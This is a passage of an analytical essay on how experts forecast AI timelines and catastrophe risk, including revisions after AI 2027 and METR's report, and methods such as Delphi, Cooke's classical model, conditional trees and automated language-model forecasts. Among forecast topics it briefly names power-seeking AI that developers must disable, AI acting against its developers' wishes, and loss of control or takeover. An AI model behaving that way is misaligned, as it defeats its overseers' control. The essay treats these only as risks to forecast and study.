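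The two studies together can't show whether experts respond to bad news as readily as to good, because only the forecasters who had received reassuring news had a chance to revise their forecasts in public. The others were not surveyed again after alarming news made their forecast out of date. The trial also tested models that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones.

### The dates in *AI 2027*

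*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presented a scenario in which AI surpassed the best human programmers in March 2027. The group that wrote it, which now publishes as the AI Futures Project, has since revised its dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. Many others also moved their dates both ways. Wiblin (2026) recalls that expectations of early AGI spread after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that people then shifted in the second half of 2025 to later dates than before.

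Reporters often described the first change as a retreat. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and gives the new date for superintelligence as around 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that some newspapers confused different kinds of date and took the default settings on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view when they were Lifland's.

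The scenario used its authors' most likely year (the mode), which can come well before their median, the date by which they think there is an even chance. In August 2026, for example, Lifland forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. He gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% only by October 2070. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. All three forecasters assumed that companies would go as fast as they can.

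In the same month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in their scenario, *AI 2027*. At 80% of the predicted pace, the 23 months between the scenario's publication and the arrival of the superhuman programmer become about 29, which moves the arrival to September 2027. Some things went faster than in the scenario. Todd notes, for example, that it gave the largest AI company yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

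One method Kokotajlo used starts from how much AI speeds up a programmer's work. He put the speed-up at 2 times in August 2026, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and set the threshold for an automated coder at 20 times. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The doubling time is uncertain, and using 3.6 months instead, a figure he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date about six months earlier, to around the end of 2027.

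On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic, for which its researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

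Their reason was that the report had contradicted their own model. They calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They treated this as a failure of the model and listed possible causes, whereas most of Tetlock's political experts had defended their theories when their forecasts failed.

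This surprise was easy for the authors to accept because it supported the case for urgency they had been making publicly for over a year. The slow results of 2025 were a harder test, because a later date made their best-known work look wrong, but they still moved their dates back. Judging by their dates, they revise their forecasts in both directions.

They may have moved too far in November. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence behind the 80% figure, and the low end of METR's range would have been much less surprising under the model. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people are updating too quickly. Skeptics usually accept that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt that the resulting AI would quickly master everything else, because data on other kinds of work is hard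 to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that question, so it should barely change anyone's estimate.

By contrast, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already reporting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still puts the probability of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

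The numbers that *AI 2027* announced in November are about AI's abilities. On the danger, *AI 2027* argued that companies aren't on track to make a system with those abilities safe, and that governments should arrange a pause. If such a system arrives earlier, that argument becomes more urgent because there is less time for safety research, but the earlier date isn't new evidence that the safety problem is hard.

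### Odds on an Olympiad medal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI to advance in sudden jumps, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected smoother growth. In a debate published in late 2021, they looked for events on which their forecasts would differ. One was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano settled on 8%.

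AI systems reached gold standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely. Christiano had given it 8%, about the same as the 8.6% from the experts in the 2022 tournament, and Yudkowsky had given it at least twice Christiano's probability. If these forecasts fairly represent the two men's theories of AI progress, someone who had been 70% confident in Christiano's theory should have dropped to about 54%. One result is too little evidence to settle how AI progress works, and it is not direct evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

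By November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mowshowitz presents Christiano's new predictions as a response to METR's report. In this case, his forecast of danger changed along with his forecast of speed, but nobody can score "reasonable chance" because it could mean 5% or 40%.

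In her predictions for 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, put the chance of nearly full automation of AI research that year at 10% and the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control at 0.5%. After the report came out, she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. She also expects that the resulting systems could easily defeat humanity in a conflict. A reader can accept this claim about their capabilities and still disagree with her about whether they would use them that way.

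### The skeptics' predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, has a mixed record. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would advance in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. By October 2026 AI had reportedly solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. If most of those results hold up, Marcus was badly wrong. But he gave no probability, so nobody can calculate how much he should revise his views.

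He has also made checkable predictions. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and he named five tasks he thought AI would still be unable to do, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary written proofs into a form that a computer can verify. The deadline hasn't passed. Progress in mathematics counts against his prediction about proofs but not the one about cooking, and he could be wrong about proofs and still be right that AI lacks general intelligence.

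Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting events. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test. That result doesn't refute the prediction, but it leaves little margin if models keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor's joint statement with the *AI 2027* team clarified their position, but they didn't present it as a change in their forecast.

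Their larger claim, that institutions adopt AI slowly, has done better so far, since the effects on employment and national income have been small. The technology writer Ramez Naam adds evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares well-known forecasts based on tests with clear right answers to OpenAI's data on its own staff's real work. In that data, the length of task that AI could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or the trend in METR's tests would predict.

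Naam's data and METR's report come from different companies and measure different things, so both could be right. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion should still say how slow real work would have to remain before they moved their dates later, and skeptics should say how much faster research would have to become before they moved theirs earlier.

### Who publishes a revision

Forecasters who revise their predictions in public aren't typical. Someone who writes about AI for a living gains readers by announcing a change of mind, while a professor who no longer believes a forecast from 2023 has no reason to mention it. People also choose which of their old predictions to grade. LEAP avoids this selective grading by asking everyone the same questions, but panelists who are tired of being wrong may be the first to drop out.

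The revisions of November 2026 are also far from independent. Forecasters made nearly all of them in response to one partly redacted report, and they know one another well. Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married, according to Mother Jones. Alarm from several forecasters in the same month may therefore be little stronger evidence than alarm from one.

A forecaster can also shorten a timeline and rightly leave the risk estimate almost unchanged if its deadline is far enough away. Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks that, whenever it comes, it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. The risk by 2100 is 18%. If new results persuade this person that AGI will come 15 years sooner, the risk by 2100 can't go above 20%, because AGI was already nearly certain to arrive by then. But if the chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 30% to 70%, the risk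 by 2040 should rise from 6% to 14%.

To judge whether a forecaster has taken account of news about AI progress, observers should look first at the risk figures for 2030 and 2050. A steady figure for 2100 is reasonable only if AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and LEAP's panelists don't seem to believe that. In the written explanations that the Forecasting Research Institute collected for wave 9, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. If they come to expect AGI sooner, by that reasoning they should also raise their figures for 2100.

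## Tests of structured elicitation methods

Repeated surveys record how experts revise their forecasts but do little to change how they reach them. Structured elicitation attempts that by taking experts through a fixed procedure for giving probabilities and reasons, then combining the answers. Some procedures add to the scenarios that forecasters consider. Others improve the probabilities they give to scenarios already on the list, or decide whose probabilities should count most. A method can do one of these jobs well and be useless for the others, so it matters which fault each one targets:

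| Method | Fault it targets | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Senior or forceful people sway the group | Probabilities, and scenarios if experts help write the list |
| IDEA | Experts read a question differently and state too narrow a range | Probabilities |
| Cooke's classical model | Overconfident experts count as much as accurate ones | Each expert's weight |
| Conditional trees | Forecasters study questions whose answers would change nobody's mind | Scenarios and the questions asked about them |
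| Scenario planning | Planners prepare for a single expected future | Scenarios |
| Considering the opposite | People look for flaws only in unwelcome evidence | Probabilities, and sometimes scenarios |
| Automated forecasts | Surveys of experts are slow and expensive | How often anyone can ask |

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds of questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360, so a hundredfold disagreement had shrunk to about twofold. Nobody found out whether the final answers were accurate, because no such attack took place.

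The usual steps are:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts answer again, and may keep or change their earlier answers.
4. The facilitator repeats this for a set number of rounds, or until the answers settle, and then takes the median or the average.

Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and the famous one can back down without embarrassment.

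Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi around 2000. They found that it did better than a simple average of people's separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. That is a good record, but many of the participants were students, and many of the questions had answers in a reference book. Delphi improves a group's answer when people who know little change their answers more than people who know a lot. On a question about human extinction from AI, the people who refuse to change their answers may just be the most stubborn, and they will still pull the panel toward their view.

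The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman and colleagues developed in Australia, adds a conversation to the process. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, along with the chance that the truth lies inside the range.
2. Discuss: the experts see everyone's answers without names, compare their evidence and clear up different readings of the question.
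3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of answers. They don't have to agree.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator averages the second answers.

Asking for the two extremes before the best guess should stop people from fixing on one number and adding a token margin. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people, who worked in eight groups to forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. When the forecasts were compared with the actual outcomes, the groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and answers improved further after the discussion round. However, every group followed the full protocol, so some of the improvement may have come from answering twice.

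Neither method has a comparable test on AI risk. The largest recent use of Delphi on the subject is MIT's survey of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the highest probability of catastrophe by 2030, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, which can be precise in a large panel even when its members disagree widely. If 50 experts had rated this risk, an interval of that width would imply that their estimates had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, almost as large as the average.

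The experts disagreed about priorities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when the experts each named their top three concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists. If they had chosen at random from the 24 risks, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of lists.

The 24 categories came from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Using so many sources is a sensible way to include scenarios that any one expert would miss. But a category such as "dangerous capabilities" covers many scenarios, and the study acknowledges that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. For example, if two experts both answered 20%, one might have been thinking of an engineered disease and the other of a runaway AI.

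The scale of harms also left out harm to AI systems themselves, although that was one of the 24 risks. The organisers told experts to adapt the human rights column, and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. More rounds would not have solved this, because the experts needed a different scale.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

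Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert's judgment equal weight. In 1991, Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out an alternative, which he called the classical model. It gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Analysts have used it to assess the risks of nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, among other dangers.

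For each test question, an expert gives three values: one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Call these expected shares p and the observed shares s. With N questions, the model calculates:

calibration = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ s log(s/p)

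This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It's close to 1 for an excellent record and close to 0 for a terrible one.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give enormous ranges, so the model also scores how informative their answers are. For one question, let r be the share of the whole plausible range that lies inside each of the expert's four intervals. Then:

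information = Σ p log(p/r)

The model uses natural logarithms and averages this score over the questions. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a chosen cutoff.

Suppose three imaginary experts answer 20 test questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and each always gives 50 as the middle value:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
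|---|---|---|---|
| Range from the 5% to the 95% value | 20 to 80 | 35 to 65 | 45 to 55 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.0001 |
| Information | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Calibration × information | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Share of the weight | 31% | 69% | 0% |

Cleo's ranges should have contained 18 of the 20 answers but contained only 10. Ben was slightly less well calibrated than Ana, but his ranges were much narrower, so he received more than twice as much weight as she did. If Ana, Ben and Cleo put the chance of an accident at 10%, 4% and 40%, the plain average is 18% and the weighted average is 5.9%.

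Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional applications of the model in 2017. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result, which favours performance weights. The advantage was smaller on questions held back from the weighting, but most of the studies still showed one. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found little improvement on held-back questions in an earlier set of studies. On the whole, the evidence favours the model, provided the test questions resemble the question being forecast.

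That condition is very hard to meet for AI catastrophe. Volcanologists can be tested on records of past eruptions, but there are no past AI catastrophes, and the AI forecasts that have resolved are mostly about test scores, spending and revenue. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so weighting participants by their accuracy would have changed the combined estimate mostly at random.

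Cooke's calibration formula also assumes that errors on different questions are independent. Twenty questions about AI test scores might all depend on whether one new training method works. An expert who didn't foresee the method could get all 20 wrong, and the formula would count this one mistake as overwhelming evidence of poor calibration. Since nearly everyone in the tournament underestimated AI progress, Cooke's model might have given nearly everyone a weight close to zero.

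If none of the experts has thought of a particular route to catastrophe, giving more weight to those who do best on test questions will not add it, even if the questions are perfect.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree starts from the catastrophe and works back to nearer events that would make it more or less likely. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then usually described one path of increasingly strong warning signs at three earlier dates. For each sign, they gave their probability of extinction if it appeared. They had to choose events they considered at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event on the path had happened. A $1,000 prize went to interviewees whose ideas produced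 the most valuable questions.

The interviewers' colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions. For example, one expert's worry about AI systems gradually excluding people from society might become a question about whether, by 2030, such systems in some country will stop at least 5% of adults from voting or freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year.

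Eight skeptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and five people standing in for worried experts ranked them. These results helped the researchers choose a small set for closer study. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 worried experts answered random subsets. McCaslin and colleagues measured each question's value of information as a share of the maximum, as in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the eight superforecasters had also taken part. These are some of the average scores:

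| Event | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, travel, housing or the internet by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI system that seeks power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No artificial general intelligence that experts consider aligned exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI systems make purchases on their own by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
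| Machines reach parity with human intelligence (from a public forecasting site) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters also scored ten popular AI questions from the public sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the public sites (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions and people, this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

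The interview questions' ninefold advantage is small in absolute terms, because the public questions scored close to zero. The interview questions for 2030 were expected to remove about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with a little over 0.1% for the public ones. One superforecaster's strong opinion also raised the score of the question about exclusion from society, but without that question, the interview questions still scored about seven times as high as the public ones, based on the published scores.

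The comparison was also uneven. The researchers chose most of the interview questions partly for how informative these same superforecasters had found them, but chose the public questions for their popularity. To check the effect of this selection, they included two interview questions picked at random from those that ranked low with both groups. The superforecasters found these no more informative than the better public questions. The selection may therefore have contributed as much to the result as the interviews did, although it is part of the method.

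The worried experts scored only two public questions. They ranked the one about machines reaching human intelligence third out of six for the later dates, ahead of three questions from the interviews. They also gave a fairly high score to the question about AI making purchases, one of the two the researchers had included at random. So the evidence that interviews produce better questions comes almost entirely from people who think the danger is tiny.

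The trees brought in subjects that the public sites had neglected. Harms caused by AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions, compared with 7% on the public sites. A member of the research team also compared 31 suggestions about alignment with the existing public questions and judged that only two were mostly or fully covered. Many interviewees said that the exercise had made them think in new ways, but nobody recorded which scenarios they had considered beforehand, so the study doesn't measure how far the trees widened the range of scenarios each expert considered.

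A tree also leaves a lot out:

- The rule that events should be at least 10% likely removes the improbable surprises that a forecaster most easily overlooks.
- Most interviews followed a path toward danger, so they yielded fewer signs of things going well.
- A tree has no branch for events that nobody mentioned.
- The only outcome was human extinction, so a permanent loss of control that left people alive would not count.
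- Events interact. The superforecasters gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four events, but ten events would have 1,024 combinations.

Of the 21 experts whom the researchers found through their funder and contacts, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The three superforecasters added some skepticism, but three people are too few to represent every kind of skeptic.

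Forecasters also found conditional probabilities difficult, and their first answers often broke the rules of probability. An example is a 1% chance of extinction alongside a 20% chance of an event that would raise it to 10%. The last two figures alone imply at least a 2% chance of extinction. The survey prompted forecasters to correct such answers, but consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. No one can check the first of the trees' predicted revisions until 2030.

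The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises the more basic difficulty that people who disagree often use different concepts to describe the world. A worried expert may think about an AI system's goals, while a skeptic thinks about who owns the computers and the power stations. If both answer the same list of "what if" questions, their answers may not show why they disagree. The post suggests trying the other person's model with your own probabilities, which is easier than building a model from nothing.

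*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to look for missing scenarios. It argues that current methods often test a few selected dangers, with no serious attempt to map the routes to harm. The proposed method adapts a technique from industries such as nuclear power, in which analysts go through the parts of a system one by one and trace how each could cause damage. This should find more scenarios than asking experts what comes to mind, but no controlled comparison has yet shown that it finds dangers in AI that other methods miss.

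### Scenario planning and considering the opposite

Companies and governments have used scenario planning since the 1960s. A group chooses the uncertainties that matter most, writes several contrasting stories about the future, and checks how its plans would fare in each. Supporters of scenario planning have many success stories but few controlled tests, and most of those tests measure confidence or preferences instead of accuracy.

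Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found in an experiment that management students who completed a full scenario exercise were less swayed by how a decision was worded. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied transport professionals in real workshops about the future of American freight. After working through a scenario, the professionals favoured an investment more if it would be useful in that future and less if it wouldn't. Considering several scenarios did not reliably make them less confident, although the technique is meant to correct overconfidence.

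Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal (2019) found that giving people an optimistic and a pessimistic story while they forecast a product's sales could worsen both their forecasts and their production decisions. Tetlock's foxes also gave inflated probabilities after working through detailed scenarios. A safer procedure would use the stories to add possibilities, then have the forecaster reassign probabilities across the whole list so that they add up to 100%.

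Considering the opposite has better experimental support. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment with two sets of instructions. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. These students rated the two studies much more evenly and didn't report that their views had become more extreme. Telling people to be objective doesn't help if they already think they are, but a specific question can show them where they applied a double standard.

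Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had found something similar in 1980 with general-knowledge questions. People who wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong became better calibrated, while writing down a reason in its favour had no effect. In a 2009 experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, people estimated the dates of historical events, imagined why their estimate might be wrong and estimated again. Averaging a person's two estimates reduced the error by about 4%, compared with about 7% for averaging with a stranger's estimate.

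These gains are small, and they came from questions with definite answers. They can also disappear when people are asked for too many alternatives, as in the experiment on the Gurkha war. For someone forecasting AI risk, considering one or two plausible ways the forecast could be wrong is probably more useful than making a long list.

Intelligence agencies teach a more elaborate version, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list several explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them, looking for evidence that counts against each one. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who hadn't. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate, and their probabilities were more consistent. Adjusting everyone's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them reduced the error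 by 61%. The researchers supplied the hypotheses, so the experiment didn't test whether the technique helps analysts think of new ones.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

All these procedures take up experts' time, so organisers seldom repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts from four language models, is a quicker alternative. Every week each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The dashboard reports each model's forecast and the median of the four. It covers epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, as well as disasters that kill a tenth of humanity.

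At the launch, the models were more worried than the institute's human panel about catastrophe from any cause, as well as from AI:

| Chance that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity | Human experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

Subtracting the median for AI from the median for all causes leaves 2.2 points for other causes by 2050 among the experts and 2.5 among the models. This is only a rough guide, but the models' forecasts seem to differ from the experts' mainly on AI.

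AIRO's greatest advantage is that it can include many more questions than people would tolerate. It can cover five levels of harm at six dates, repeat every question a week later, and check whether the answers are consistent. Its frequent forecasts also include smaller disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people can observe losses on that scale and might learn something from them about the larger risks. Some of these forecasts could eventually serve as test questions of the kind Cooke's model requires. The smaller disasters would need to have similar causes to the larger ones, though, because a model that predicts ordinary cyberattacks well may still be poor at forecasting a takeover.

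Weekly updates are useful only if the changes reflect news. Harford reported in October that AIRO's forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was below 5%, down from 6% at launch. Before treating a drop of this size as good news, a reader would need to know how much the forecast varies when the same models answer again on the same day.

The conditional forecasts may be the most useful part. Assuming faster progress over the next six months raised the typical forecast for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The institute's human experts reacted more strongly to rapid progress, but they were imagining AI that matched the best humans by 2030, a much larger change than six months of faster progress.

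Language models' answers to conditional questions may be unreliable. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that in a test about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The researchers expect gradual improvement, so the weakness may already be smaller, but they think the models are still behind top superforecasters on these questions. They were preparing a better test. For now, AIRO's 1.42 has much less evidence behind it than its unconditional forecasts, which come from models that do about as well as superforecasters on ordinary short-range questions.

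A conditional forecast also differs from a prediction of what a policy would cause. Suppose a model gives a higher chance of catastrophe if governments pass emergency laws on AI. The laws might increase the risk, or governments might pass them only after something frightening happened. The institute is studying this difference by replaying Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization.

Picking the most capable models may make some forecasts worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested about 30 models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop. In Freeciv, more capable models did better on short-range forecasts (a rank correlation of 0.67 between general ability and forecast quality) but worse on the longest-range ones (−0.42). With measles records, they did better at two weeks and worse at 16 to 20. In simulated epidemics, they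 did better when cases grew linearly (0.61) but worse when cases grew exponentially before a sudden fall (−0.62). When growth was exponential, they recognised the trend and extended the top of their range much too far, which suggests a reason for the reversals in Freeciv and measles.

One of these failures shows that a scenario can be listed without being taken seriously. When forecasting 1980s prices in Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. A longer list of scenarios would not have helped, because the model had already named the right one.

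The result may not carry over to AIRO. Merrill and colleagues tested older models and mostly limited how much they could reason, although a smaller group with full reasoning did even worse. Identifying the subject removed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. Language models have so far made the opposite mistake in forecasts about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. This evidence doesn't show whether AIRO's figures for 2050 are too high or too low.

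The four launch models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, could also share a scenario set. The institute allows only one model per family, but models from the same company probably have much of their training in common, and all four can find the same famous forecasts online. Language models now write some of that material. GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND, which people then checked and revised. Taking the median of the four models' forecasts won't account for a possibility that all of them leave out.

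The models' forecasts for 2050 differ by a factor of five, but the models could still be using the same list of scenarios and giving them different weights. It is also hard to make a model adopt another theory. The institute's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that a model asked to forecast as someone who expects very fast progress raises all its estimates about AI without working out what that view implies.

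The institute could test whether the four models overlook the same scenarios by having each one list its scenarios before searching the web, then comparing the lists with those of human experts who had also worked alone. It could then describe to each model a scenario missing from all four models' lists. If every model's total rose sharply, their earlier agreement would have come partly from omitting the same scenario.
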